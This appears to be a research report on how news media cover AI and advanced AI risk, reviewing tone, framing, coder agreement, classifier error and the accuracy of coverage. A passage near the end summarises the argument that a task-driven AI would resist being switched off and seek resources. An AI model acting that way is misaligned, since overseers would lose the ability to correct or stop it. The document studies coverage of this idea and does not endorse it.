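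The tone of AI coverage varies by subject, and news about medical AI is unusually positive. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* examined 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, most of them British, and classed 78 as positive and four as negative. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI* found that coverage of AI for screening and diagnosis was far more positive than coverage of AI in general. Piper and Pearman found that North American newspapers portrayed AI most negatively in articles about politics.

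The average tone of AI coverage can change because the mix of subjects changes. Suppose 85% of medical AI stories and 35% of all other AI stories are positive. If medicine accounts for 40% of AI stories, 55% of all AI stories will be positive. If its share falls to 20%, the overall figure drops to 45%, even though coverage of each subject is as positive as before. Paluch acknowledged that such a shift could explain part of the decline in tone.

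A study of headlines can't show that coverage has become more negative since an earlier study of full articles, because headlines have only a few words in which to attract attention and may well exaggerate the mood of the articles beneath them. Roe and Perkins, in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (2023), studied 671 headlines about AI from the British press between January and May 2023, a period that included the Pause letter. They sorted the headlines into themes without scoring them, and found a "complex and at times paradoxical" picture in which some headlines promoted useful applications and others warned of danger. *The guarded engagement loop*, a paper about the adoption of generative AI, summarises a larger study of headlines from around the world, in which most were neutral but negative headlines outnumbered positive ones.

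Paluch also used a second word list to measure what the thesis calls foresight, the balance between hopeful and fearful language about the future. This balance became more hopeful by 0.026 standard deviations a year, while the Tone score for the same articles fell. The coverage could therefore be described as growing either gloomier or more hopeful, depending on the measure. Paluch suggests that reporters became more cautious about AI's present effects while continuing to describe its future as an opportunity. That is possible, but word lists can't confirm it because they don't show whether the gloomy words referred to AI.

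This weakness makes it difficult to link changes in tone to events. Paluch compared tone in the 30 days before and after the release of three OpenAI models. Tone did not change significantly overall around ChatGPT's release, but it worsened after 28 May 2020, when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. A police officer had killed George Floyd three days earlier, and Floyd's death and the protests that followed seem a much more likely cause than GPT-3, which at first attracted little attention outside technical circles. Yi and colleagues found that media sentiment towards AI became more negative after Floyd's death, which made people more sensitive to social bias. Their articles ran from May 2019 to May 2021, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI may have everything to do* (2023), so the two studies cover the same weeks.

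### Did AI coverage darken more than other news?

Even a real decline in the tone of AI coverage would not show that journalists had turned against AI, because other news may have become more negative too. Big Think reports that three researchers in New Zealand used a neural network to score 23 million headlines for emotion and found that headlines had become markedly more negative over about two decades. Paluch did not compare AI articles with articles on other subjects, so the small decline in the tone of AI coverage may be part of this general trend.

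To separate a change specific to AI coverage from a general change in news tone, a researcher would have to measure AI articles and other articles from the same outlets with the same instrument, at the beginning and end of the period. Suppose the negative share rises from 25% to 33% for AI articles and from 33% to 41% for other articles. Both have risen by eight percentage points, so AI coverage has become more negative, but by no more than other coverage. If the figure for other articles had stayed at 33%, the rise would be specific to AI.

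Piper and Pearman come closest to making this comparison, but only for a single period. They used two language models to score 8,924 articles mainly about AI and 4,000 articles on other subjects. The articles were in English and were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. In North America, the estimated chance that an article was negative was 33.1% for AI articles and 40.8% for the comparison articles. In the other regions, it was between 12.8% and 14.7% for AI articles and between 14.9% and 24.5% for the comparison articles. By these estimates, North American coverage was more negative than coverage in the other regions for both groups of articles, but it was less negative about AI than about other subjects.

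The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the comparison articles came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", not from a random sample of the news. Piper and Pearman had set them aside because AI was not a central topic. Some mentioned AI in passing, and others were false hits, such as stories about Air India. Second, and more seriously, both published wordings of the tone question are about how the story portrays AI, and the paper gives no separate wording for the comparison articles. It is therefore unclear what a language model's answer measures when the article is about an airline.

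Piper and Pearman also had the models summarise the moral of each story, and used keywords such as "risk", "responsibility" and "safety" to check whether it was cautionary. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5.0 points after they adjusted for whether each article was positive or negative. They conclude that most of the extra caution goes along with the region's generally negative news. That may be right, but the same models judged both the tone and the moral. Warning about AI is likely to make an article count as negative, so adjusting for tone may remove some of the concern they wanted to measure.

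None of this evidence shows that AI coverage became more negative faster than the rest of the news did, and Piper and Pearman's figures suggest that it was, if anything, less negative between 2022 and 2024. Neither the articles they analyzed nor those Paluch analyzed go beyond 2024, so they miss FLI's superintelligence statement in October 2025 and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, either of which could have changed the tone of coverage.

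### Why average tone cannot settle the dispute

The tone studies are fairly strong evidence against the complaint that AI news in general is relentlessly negative. They provide very little evidence on whether coverage of advanced AI risk became more positive or more negative, because that coverage is too small a part of what they measured. Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few of their 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

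Suppose 3% of AI articles are about advanced AI risk, and software scores tone from −1 to +1. At first, all of these articles are light-hearted columns that mock the idea, and they score +0.2. A few years later, they are all careful explanations of why some researchers are worried, and they score −0.6. People in AI safety would consider this a large improvement. But the average score for all AI articles would fall by only 0.024, which a few extra stories about medical breakthroughs could easily offset.

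Averages also combine opposite kinds of negativity. The drawback of AI that Vicsek and colleagues recorded most often, by far, was that it doesn't work very well, which appeared in 53% of articles. Fast and Horvitz found that worries about AI's lack of progress peaked in the *New York Times* in 1988, when the industry was failing to deliver what it had promised. An article that calls AI overpriced and disappointing is negative, and so is one that warns AI may become too powerful to control. But someone who believes the first article has less reason to worry about the danger described in the second. If a newspaper replaced ten articles of the first kind with ten equally negative articles of the second, its coverage of advanced AI risk would grow a great deal while its average tone stayed the same.

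Even "dystopian" categories can be too broad. Cools and colleagues describe the "Frankenstein monster" category as covering a crucial threat to humankind, but their example is a machine that takes over jobs, and the category was especially prominent in articles about work. More articles in this category could mean more coverage of extinction, unemployment, or both.

Scoring only articles about advanced AI risk could avoid some of these problems, because stories about medical breakthroughs or disappointing chatbots would no longer affect the average. But with word lists, even accurate articles would still get lower scores for using the gloomy words that the subject requires.

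Tone would be more useful for comparing articles about the same event. Every reporter who covered the extinction statement had the same 22 words, so differences in emotional language between their articles would mostly reflect their own or their editors' choices. A researcher who did the same for coverage of Hawking's 2014 interview could see whether reporters had started adding less drama of their own. None of the tone studies made such a comparison. The comparison would measure how lurid the writing was, but someone would still have to read the articles to find out whether they explained the argument correctly or treated the people making it as reasonable.

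## Framing: which risks the coverage describes

Researchers who study framing look at which dangers an article describes, so their work should come closer to showing what happened to coverage of advanced AI risk than studies of how gloomy articles are. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) quotes the communication scholar Robert Entman's 1993 definition of framing, in which a frame promotes a definition of a problem, its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy.

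*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a CNN report headlined "US general warns of out-of-control killer robots". General Paul Selva, then America's second-highest-ranking military officer, wanted to keep the ethical rules of war in place, because otherwise people might unleash "a set of robots that we don't know how to control". The report contains all four of Entman's elements. The problem is robots that nobody can control, the cause is armed forces that give up restraints on their weapons, the moral judgment is that unleashing such robots on humanity would be wrong, and the remedy is to keep the rules. Another reporter could have framed the same remarks as a story about America restricting itself while its rivals build these weapons.

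Researchers can look for frames in two ways. They can list the frames in advance and write rules for recognising each one. They can then apply the same rules to every year's articles, but they will find only the frames on the list. Or they can let software group articles by vocabulary and then decide what each group is about. A topic model, for instance, treats each article as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a set of words that often occur together. This second method can find subjects the researchers hadn't thought of, but it may also merge subjects they wanted to keep apart.

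The CNN report would be difficult for both methods. With a fixed list, the result depends on whether the list has separate categories for autonomous weapons and machines that escape control, and on which category the rules assign when an article mentions both. A topic model would probably group the report with other articles about weapons, based on words like "war", "military" and "robots". That group would include articles that call for a ban, articles that oppose one, and articles about defence contracts. The model would identify the subject correctly but miss most of what Entman meant by a frame.

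### Killer robots after 2015

The study most directly relevant to 2015 seems to be *Contending Frames*, by Imbrie and three colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They used 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources in the LexisNexis archive for 2012 to 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI.

Imbrie and colleagues chose four frames in advance and searched for phrases typical of each. "Competition" presents AI as a race, for example between America and China. "World Without Work" describes machines replacing human labour, and "Economic Gold Rush" describes AI making the world much richer. "Killer Robots" is about autonomous weapons. Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6% of those that mentioned AI, matched any of the four. Many of the articles that didn't match were financial reports or advertisements, or mentioned AI only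 in passing.

| Frame | Matches, 2012–2020 | Matches in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

(The matches add up to more than 3,207 because some articles matched two frames.)

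In 2015 Killer Robots was almost as common as Competition, but by 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that early concern about military AI had become less salient, at least for the time being. The decline is much weaker evidence than it first appears that journalists lost interest in killer robots after 2015.

Killer Robots articles made up a smaller share of AI coverage in 2020, even though the search found 96 of them in American outlets that year, compared with an average of 48 a year from 2012 to 2019. The share fell because other AI news had grown much faster. The percentages for 2020 imply about 56,000 AI articles in that year alone, nearly half of the total for all nine years.

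Much of that other AI news came from press releases. Three services that distribute them, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 43% of the articles that mentioned AI. PR Newswire was also the top source of articles that used any of the four frames, but it had only 27 Killer Robots matches, compared with 121 for the *New York Times*. The three services account for only 36 of the 480 Killer Robots matches. Excluding their articles would raise the frame's share of AI articles over the whole period from about 0.4% to about 0.6%. If company announcements about AI increased faster than news reports did, the share of Killer Robots would have fallen even if journalists had not changed how they covered AI.

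Three of the four frames peaked in the same year, 2015, which is also suspicious. A simple explanation for at least part of this is that routine product and business news, which matches none of the frames, was still a smaller part of AI coverage then. Imbrie and colleagues point out that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was active that year, but that would not explain why articles about job losses peaked too.

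The most serious problem for anyone interested in advanced AI risk is the list of search terms. An article counted as Killer Robots if it mentioned AI and contained a phrase such as "autonomous weapons", "laws of war", "human control", "autonomy", "threat to humanity" or "existential risk", or if "ban" or "prohibition" appeared near a mention of AI. An explanation of Bostrom's argument that used the phrase "existential risk" would therefore count as a killer-robot story, even if it never mentioned weapons. So might a report on a city's plan to ban AI-powered facial recognition. Elon Musk was the person these articles mentioned most often, which suggests that some of them were about advanced AI risk, although he has also signed open letters against autonomous weapons.

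The decline after 2015 could therefore mean that autonomous weapons, advanced AI risk, or both made up a smaller share of AI news. Imbrie and colleagues published their search patterns, so anyone with access to the archive could separate the two by rerunning the search without "existential risk" and "threat to humanity".

They also checked what the search had missed, and in a sample of 250 articles they found "only six" that should have matched one of the frames. Six in 250 is 2.4%, and about 122,000 AI articles had not matched. If the sample is typical, the search missed around 2,900 articles, nearly as many as it found. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1,000 to about 6,000. These misses would distort the trend only if the search missed a larger proportion in some years than in others, and six articles are too few to tell whether it did.

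### Newspapers and technology sites before ChatGPT

Chuan and colleagues had people read the articles, which avoids some of these problems. They searched five American newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018 and found 2,485 articles, most of them in the *New York Times*. They drew a random sample of 399, in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's share of the total, and trained three graduate students to code it.

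Unlike many researchers, the students distinguished an article's topic from its frame, the perspective from which it presents that topic. They recorded whether each article focused on individuals or on society, whether it described a single event or a broader development, and any risks and benefits it mentioned. Business and the economy was the most common main topic, with 143 articles, while "threat" was the main topic of 34. Articles about threats tended to discuss broad developments and society as a whole, whereas business articles usually reported single events. Half of the 34 threat articles also mentioned benefits of AI.

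The students also rated how specifically each article discussed each risk, on a three-point scale. Articles were fairly specific about misuse, job losses, privacy and AI's shortcomings. They were vaguer about threats to human existence, a "runaway train" and unforeseeable dangers. This is one of the few findings from before ChatGPT that directly concerns advanced AI risk, and it suggests that newspapers often mentioned the danger without explaining how it would come about. This may not be entirely the journalists' fault, since they had no actual disaster to describe, as they did with job losses.

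The sample is too small to show whether this changed in 2015. It contains ten articles from 2014 and 24 from 2015, so one article moves the 2015 figures by about four percentage points. Chuan and colleagues found that articles covering threats reached their highest level in 2018, and that negative articles also became more numerous. The 2018 figures are more reliable because the sample has 142 articles from that year, but the earlier years they are compared with have very few.

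Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to identify the frames. They collected 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, published between January 2010 and May 2021. Their software represented each article by its nouns, verbs and adjectives, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that article but rare in the others. It then grouped the articles using k-means clustering, which chooses a set of central points, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Unlike a topic model, k-means puts each article in exactly one group. Nguyen and Hekman chose 14 groups and named them after their most characteristic words.

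None of the 14 groups is about existential risk. The nearest is probably "A.I. Weapons", with 110 articles and top words that include "military", "drone", "lethal", "letter" and "ban". The four outlets may still have covered advanced AI risk, because when software has to divide all AI news into 14 groups, a small subject that shares its vocabulary with larger ones won't get its own group. The largest group, "Robots in Culture", has 691 articles and top words that include "robot", "science", "fiction", "book" and "life". A review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* could easily have been placed there with reviews of novels. Other articles about the risk may have gone into the groups for research or government.

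Nguyen and Hekman also found that coverage in the four outlets became more critical over time. They base this on a sentiment score and a growing number of references to four risks they had chosen in advance: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. These are mostly present harms, and loss of control was not among them. Biased data was the most common, with 931 articles. The group of articles about governing AI grew from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and nearly 70% of the articles in the group mentioned biased data.

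Ryazanov and colleagues seem right to object that frames of this kind are "largely topical". "A.I. & Healthcare" is a subject, and an article in that group could present AI doctors as beneficial or dangerous. Nguyen and Hekman define a frame more loosely than Entman does, as the emphasis of some parts of a story over others. Their results show clearly which parts of society AI news was about, but show much less about who or what was blamed in the articles, or what action was recommended.

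### The year around ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues tried to examine more closely what articles say about AI. They studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The tenfold rise in attention reported in their abstract seems too high, because their own monthly averages rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, a little over sixfold.

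Ryazanov and colleagues use "frame" in a different sense from Entman's. In linguistics, a semantic frame is a typical situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles people and things play in it. The verb "warn", for example, evokes a situation in which a speaker gives somebody a message about some topic. They used software to label the semantic frames in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, then picked out 19 frames related to danger, such as "Warning", "Weapon", "Theft" and "Being at risk".

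The share of articles with at least one of these danger frames rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. However, the average article published after the launch also contained about 19% more labelled language about AI, and so had more chances to include one. If danger frames were scattered at random and had stayed as common as before, the extra language alone would have raised the share to about 43%. The proportion of all labelled frames that had to do with danger is a better measure, because the length of articles doesn't affect it. It rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%. The biggest change was in "Warning", whose share tripled.

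A sentence about AI can contain a danger frame without presenting AI as the danger, for example when it describes software that detects fraud. Two people therefore read 200 sentences with danger frames from before the launch and 200 from after it. One reader classed AI as the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. This is stronger evidence of a shift than the automatic count. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but the share of sentences describing broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to 28% for one reader and 30.5% for the other.

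Some of those vague threats may have been references to advanced AI risk. Mentions of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, are a more direct clue. About 1.9% of articles mentioned it in each half of the year, 15 before the launch and 100 after. Someone reading news at random would have been far more likely to come across the idea in 2023, but its share of AI news had not grown. The measure is crude, since an article about the Pause letter might never use the term. The data also end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement came out, so they include hardly any coverage of it.

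### Where existential risk ranks

Two 2025 studies by the same three researchers cover the following period, and one of them has a separate category for existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, a language model, summarised every negative effect of AI that each article described, producing 47,731 one-sentence summaries from 16,312 articles. The model then sorted the summaries into categories that two of the researchers had developed by reading 1,060 of them.

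| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category is close to this report's definition of advanced AI risk. It covers the end of the human race, AI whose aims conflict with human interests, and loss of control that leads to war. It ranks fifth of six, but Allaham and colleagues started with 12 categories and dropped the six that GPT-4o was worst at recognising. In the sample that people coded, existential risk ranked eighth of the 12, just ahead of content safety. The existential category's 7.2% is its share of articles that reported some harm, and its share of all the AI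 articles collected is about 2.8%.

Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. Among European articles about harms, 9.0% mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.7% of North American ones. The share was lowest in Africa.

The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* by Allaham and colleagues, used the same seven MIT categories as Shen, none of which is specifically about existential risk. Extinction fell under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which accounted for 20% of American articles that reported harms. That category also includes chatbots that give unreliable answers, so it can mix fear of AI's power with complaints that AI doesn't work, as a tone score can.

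The study's examples from American outlets suggest that, in this category, left-wing outlets tended to write about AI's lack of ability or reliability, for instance that ChatGPT has no real moral compass and its safeguards break easily. Right-wing outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities, including the possibility that AI could "annihilate" humankind or take control of civilisation. The study gives these examples as illustrations and does not count them.

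The two sides also differed on the other risks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-wing articles about harms and 24.9% of left-wing ones. However, right-wing outlets often meant bias against conservatives, while left-wing outlets often meant bias against people of colour, so the same label can cover different frames even when the software applies it correctly. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 36.7% of left-wing articles and 25.7% of right-wing ones.

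None of these studies covers both 2015 and the years after ChatGPT. Killer Robots made up 0.2% of AI articles in CSET's data for 2020, and Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 2.8% of AI articles between 2022 and 2024. These two figures can't be used to measure a change in coverage, because CSET searched for phrases in an American archive full of press releases, while Allaham and colleagues used a language model on free news sites from around the world. The two categories also only partly overlap.

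### Whether coders agree

Any figure based on people sorting articles depends on how consistently they sort them. Researchers usually test this by having two or more people code the same articles independently. The percentage of articles on which the coders agree is a misleading measure of consistency for rare subjects.

Imagine that two coders each read 100 articles and mark those about advanced AI risk. Each marks ten, but they choose only five of the same ones:

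| | Second coder marks it | Second coder doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder marks it** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **First coder doesn't** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 articles, but nearly all of that agreement is on articles that obviously have nothing to do with the subject. If each coder had marked ten articles at random, they would both have marked an article 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both passed over it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. They would therefore have agreed on 82% of the articles by chance.

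Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. If each coder had marked 50 articles and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa would have been 0.8.

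Chuan and colleagues reported an average agreement of 0.8, but they used a different formula, by Perreault and Leigh, which assumes that random coders would choose every category equally often. For a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.8 on this formula corresponds to agreement on 82% of articles. The two random coders above would agree just as often, with a kappa of zero. Since 0.8 is an average over many questions, the students' agreement about threats to human existence may have been much better or worse. They also tested their agreement on only 40 articles, few of which can have mentioned such a threat.

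The two people who labeled sentences for Ryazanov and colleagues agreed more than 75% of the time, not corrected for chance. Their totals were so similar that the overall shift is hard to doubt, though the label on any single sentence is less certain. Nguyen and Hekman reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, and the first Allaham study reported 0.97. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

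High agreement shows only that coders applied the rules consistently. Two coders who followed CSET's definition exactly could both classify an article about superintelligence as a killer-robot story.

### How a classifier can create a trend

Software that sorts articles makes mistakes too, and when the subject is rare, a small change in its error rate can look like a large change in coverage. Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the proportion of irrelevant articles that the software correctly leaves out. If *p* is the true share of relevant articles, the share that the software reports is:

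observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

If 20 of 1,000 articles about AI (2%) concern advanced AI risk, software with a sensitivity of 0.8 finds 16 of them. If its specificity is 0.97, it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 980, or about 29. In total, it flags about 45 articles (4.5%), most of them by mistake.

A few years later the true share is still 2%, but specificity has fallen to 0.95. This could easily happen if journalists started using words like "risk" and "safety" in ordinary stories about chatbots. The software still finds the same 16 relevant articles, but it now wrongly flags 49 others, so the measured share is 6.5%. Coverage of advanced AI risk seems to have grown by more than 40%, although it hasn't changed.

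Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

*p* = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected share is (0.045 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.97 − 1) for the first period and (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) for the second. Both come to about 2%. But the correction works only with the right error rates for each period. A researcher who measured specificity only in the first period and used 0.97 for both would get 4.5% for the second, and would wrongly conclude that coverage had more than doubled.

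The first Allaham study contains enough information to try this correction on real data. Of the 1,060 summaries that people coded, 38 were about existential risk. GPT-4o found 95% of these, but a quarter of the summaries it labelled existential were not. This implies about 12 mistakes among the other 1,022 summaries, which is a high specificity of 98.8%. However, each article produced about three summaries, and a single wrong label was enough to count the whole article. If the mistakes were spread at random, about 3.4% of articles without any existential risk would have been counted. The correction would then lower the share of articles describing existential risk from 7.2% to about 4%. The estimate is rough because it rests on a dozen mistakes, and Allaham and colleagues say that most of GPT-4o's wrong labels, across all the categories, were still plausible. But the gap between right-wing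 and left-wing outlets is only 2.3 percentage points, so slightly different error rates could account for it.

The same study shows why researchers should check a language model's performance in each category. GPT-4o averaged 0.60 out of 1 across all the categories on a measure that combines precision and recall. It scored 0.84 for existential risk but only 0.10 for "no impact", the label for summaries that didn't describe a harm. People had given that label to 97 summaries, and GPT-4o recognised only about 5% of them. It put nearly all the rest into some category of risk, which will have made several kinds of harm look more common than they were.

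The instructions given to the model also need checking. In the prompt that Allaham and colleagues printed, existential threats are defined in terms of unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency, a definition apparently pasted in from a different category. Either the mistake is only in the printed version, or GPT-4o's answers depended on the category's name rather than its definition. GPT-4o did well in either case, but it might not have done so with a less familiar name. Wording matters even without such mistakes, as Piper and Pearman found with their questions about tone. Researchers who use a language model should therefore try several wordings, and use the same version of the model for the whole period.

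The most important check is to have people code a sample from every period without seeing the model's answers, and to keep that sample separate from the articles used to improve the prompt. A simple random sample is inefficient for a subject this rare. In the example above, 300 articles would include only about six relevant ones, and the margin of error for specificity would be about two percentage points either way, as large as the change that created the false trend. Sampling the flagged and unflagged articles separately works better. Reading a few hundred flagged articles from each period would show that precision had fallen from about 35% to 25%, exposing the problem. Estimating how many relevant articles the model missed takes more work, because only about four in a thousand unflagged articles would be relevant.

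## Accuracy: whether articles state the risk correctly

Two coders can agree that an article is about human extinction without noticing that its figures are wrong, so a researcher judging accuracy has to compare the article with something outside it. *Fidelity* is how well the article matches the letter, paper or interview it reports. *Agreement with experts* is how well its claims match what people who study AI believe. *Match with the facts* is whether its claims are true.

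An article can repeat its source exactly, and so score well on fidelity, but still get the facts wrong. In the week of the extinction statement, several mainstream outlets reported that an AI-powered US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulated test. According to Fast Company Middle East's *POV*, they had picked this up from a blog post claiming that the Air Force's head of AI had confirmed it. There had been no simulation, and an Air Force employee had only been talking about a thought experiment.

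Expert opinion can be wrong too. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) recall that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A newspaper that quoted Rutherford correctly had asked the right expert but still misled its readers.

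Fidelity is the easiest of the three to check. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. His former colleague Jacob Coxon had said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but the article quotes no probability from him. The bullet points at the top of the article merged the two claims and attributed to several researchers an estimate of more than 10% "this decade". This shortened Hubinger's forecast from ten years to about four. A coder who knew nothing about AI could find the mistake by reading the rest of the article.

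Researchers can check an article's claims about what AI systems have done against the facts, but nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction, which is the central claim about advanced AI risk. For that claim, researchers can only compare the article with expert opinion.

### Why expert opinion is a weak yardstick

The best-known evidence on what AI researchers believe comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It conducted the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. For that survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. About 10% responded, and 1,580 respondents remained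 after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the 2023 survey. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents disagreed widely. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

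With opinions this divided, a journalist can find support for very different sentences:

| Sentence in an article | Evidence for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity." | 51% gave an answer of 10% or more to three versions of the question combined. | The question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive. |
| "Most AI researchers don't expect AI to wipe out humanity." | The median answer was far below 50%. | Readers may conclude that researchers consider the risk negligible. |
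| "Hardly any AI researchers see extinction as the main problem." | Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in another study, of more than 4,000 researchers. | 46% in the AI Impacts survey thought powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. |

A coder who marked any of these sentences as wrong would mostly be objecting to its emphasis.

It is also unclear how well the survey represents expert opinion. Nine in ten of the people invited didn't respond, and they may have been more or less worried than those who did. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where it looked for people to invite. The answers also depended on how questions were worded. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more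 cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap, of more than 69 years, in an earlier survey.

Comparing articles with expert opinion can still catch the worst errors, such as claims that scientists agree AI will kill everyone or that no serious researcher is worried. But most articles make claims between these extremes, and the comparison is little help in judging their accuracy.

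### What happened to the 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is a good test of whether articles report a source accurately, because it is short and still available. Two of its four paragraphs describe the field's progress and the potential benefits of AI, which might include eradicating disease and poverty. The signatories then recommend "expanded research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and conclude that this research is important and timely. The most ominous phrases are "potential pitfalls" and "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control.

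The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong because the signatories wanted more research and did not propose to restrict any. The article was more accurate. It began by describing a pledge to ensure that AI research benefits mankind, which is a fair summary of the letter, although the signatories had not pledged anything. It correctly attributed the line about "the end of the human race" to Hawking's interview the previous month, but placed the quotation under the subheading "Rampant AI", although the letter it was reporting on contains nothing similar.

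The technology news site CNET went further in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). Statt opened by saying that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was still decades away. He wrote that the signatories had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI would not "grow beyond humanity's control". The letter contains neither the pledge nor the reference to control.

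However, Statt also told readers about the longer research document attached to the letter, and his headline looks less inaccurate beside it. In the version published later, Russell and colleagues explain that a machine that picks whatever actions best complete its task would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't finish the task if it were. It might try to acquire resources for similar reasons. They also recommend research on whether superintelligent machines are possible and how people could keep control of them. "Protect mankind from machines" is a lurid summary of a few paragraphs in a document that also covers unemployment, privacy and the liability of self-driving cars, but Statt did not invent the subject. "Sociopathic" is harder to defend, because the machine they describe needs no defect of character to act this way. Statt also referred to "when -- not if"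 machines become smarter than people, whereas Russell and colleagues claimed only that few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible.

Coders would therefore disagree about CNET's headline unless their instructions specified whether the source was the letter alone or the letter with its attachment. The same question arises with AFP's more sober *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). Its headline was accurate, but the article listed weapons, driverless cars and loss of control, all of which are in the attachment, among the concerns "raised in the letter".

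A Popular Science columnist attacked the BBC and CNET within days. He correctly called the BBC's headline a "falsehood". He also complained that neither outlet had quoted any of the researchers who helped write the letter or the attachment. This was true of the BBC, which quoted only the letter and Hawking, a signatory but not an AI researcher.

Some of the columnist's other claims are doubtful. He wrote that AI researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were in the "extreme minority", but he gave no figures, and AI Impacts didn't conduct its first survey until the following year. His main source, the Cornell University computer scientist Bart Selman, had contributed to both documents and told him that a takeover by AI was "not that big of a worry for us". The later surveys don't establish what researchers believed in January 2015, but the answers of 10% or more make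 "extreme minority" look too strong. The 3% figure would support the phrase if he meant people whose main concern was this.

The columnist also accused journalists of "lying", which requires an intention to deceive, but he did not show that any of them knew their stories were false. He thought they were rushing and using frightening headlines to attract readers, and that they skipped interviews partly as a tactic, though perhaps not a conscious one. His own column contained at least one error. He told readers that FLI had no particular urgency about superintelligence, then added a correction when Musk announced his $10 million donation, admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action.

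FLI's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), listed the BBC, CNET and *Popular Science* together as "sample media coverage" without commenting on their quality.

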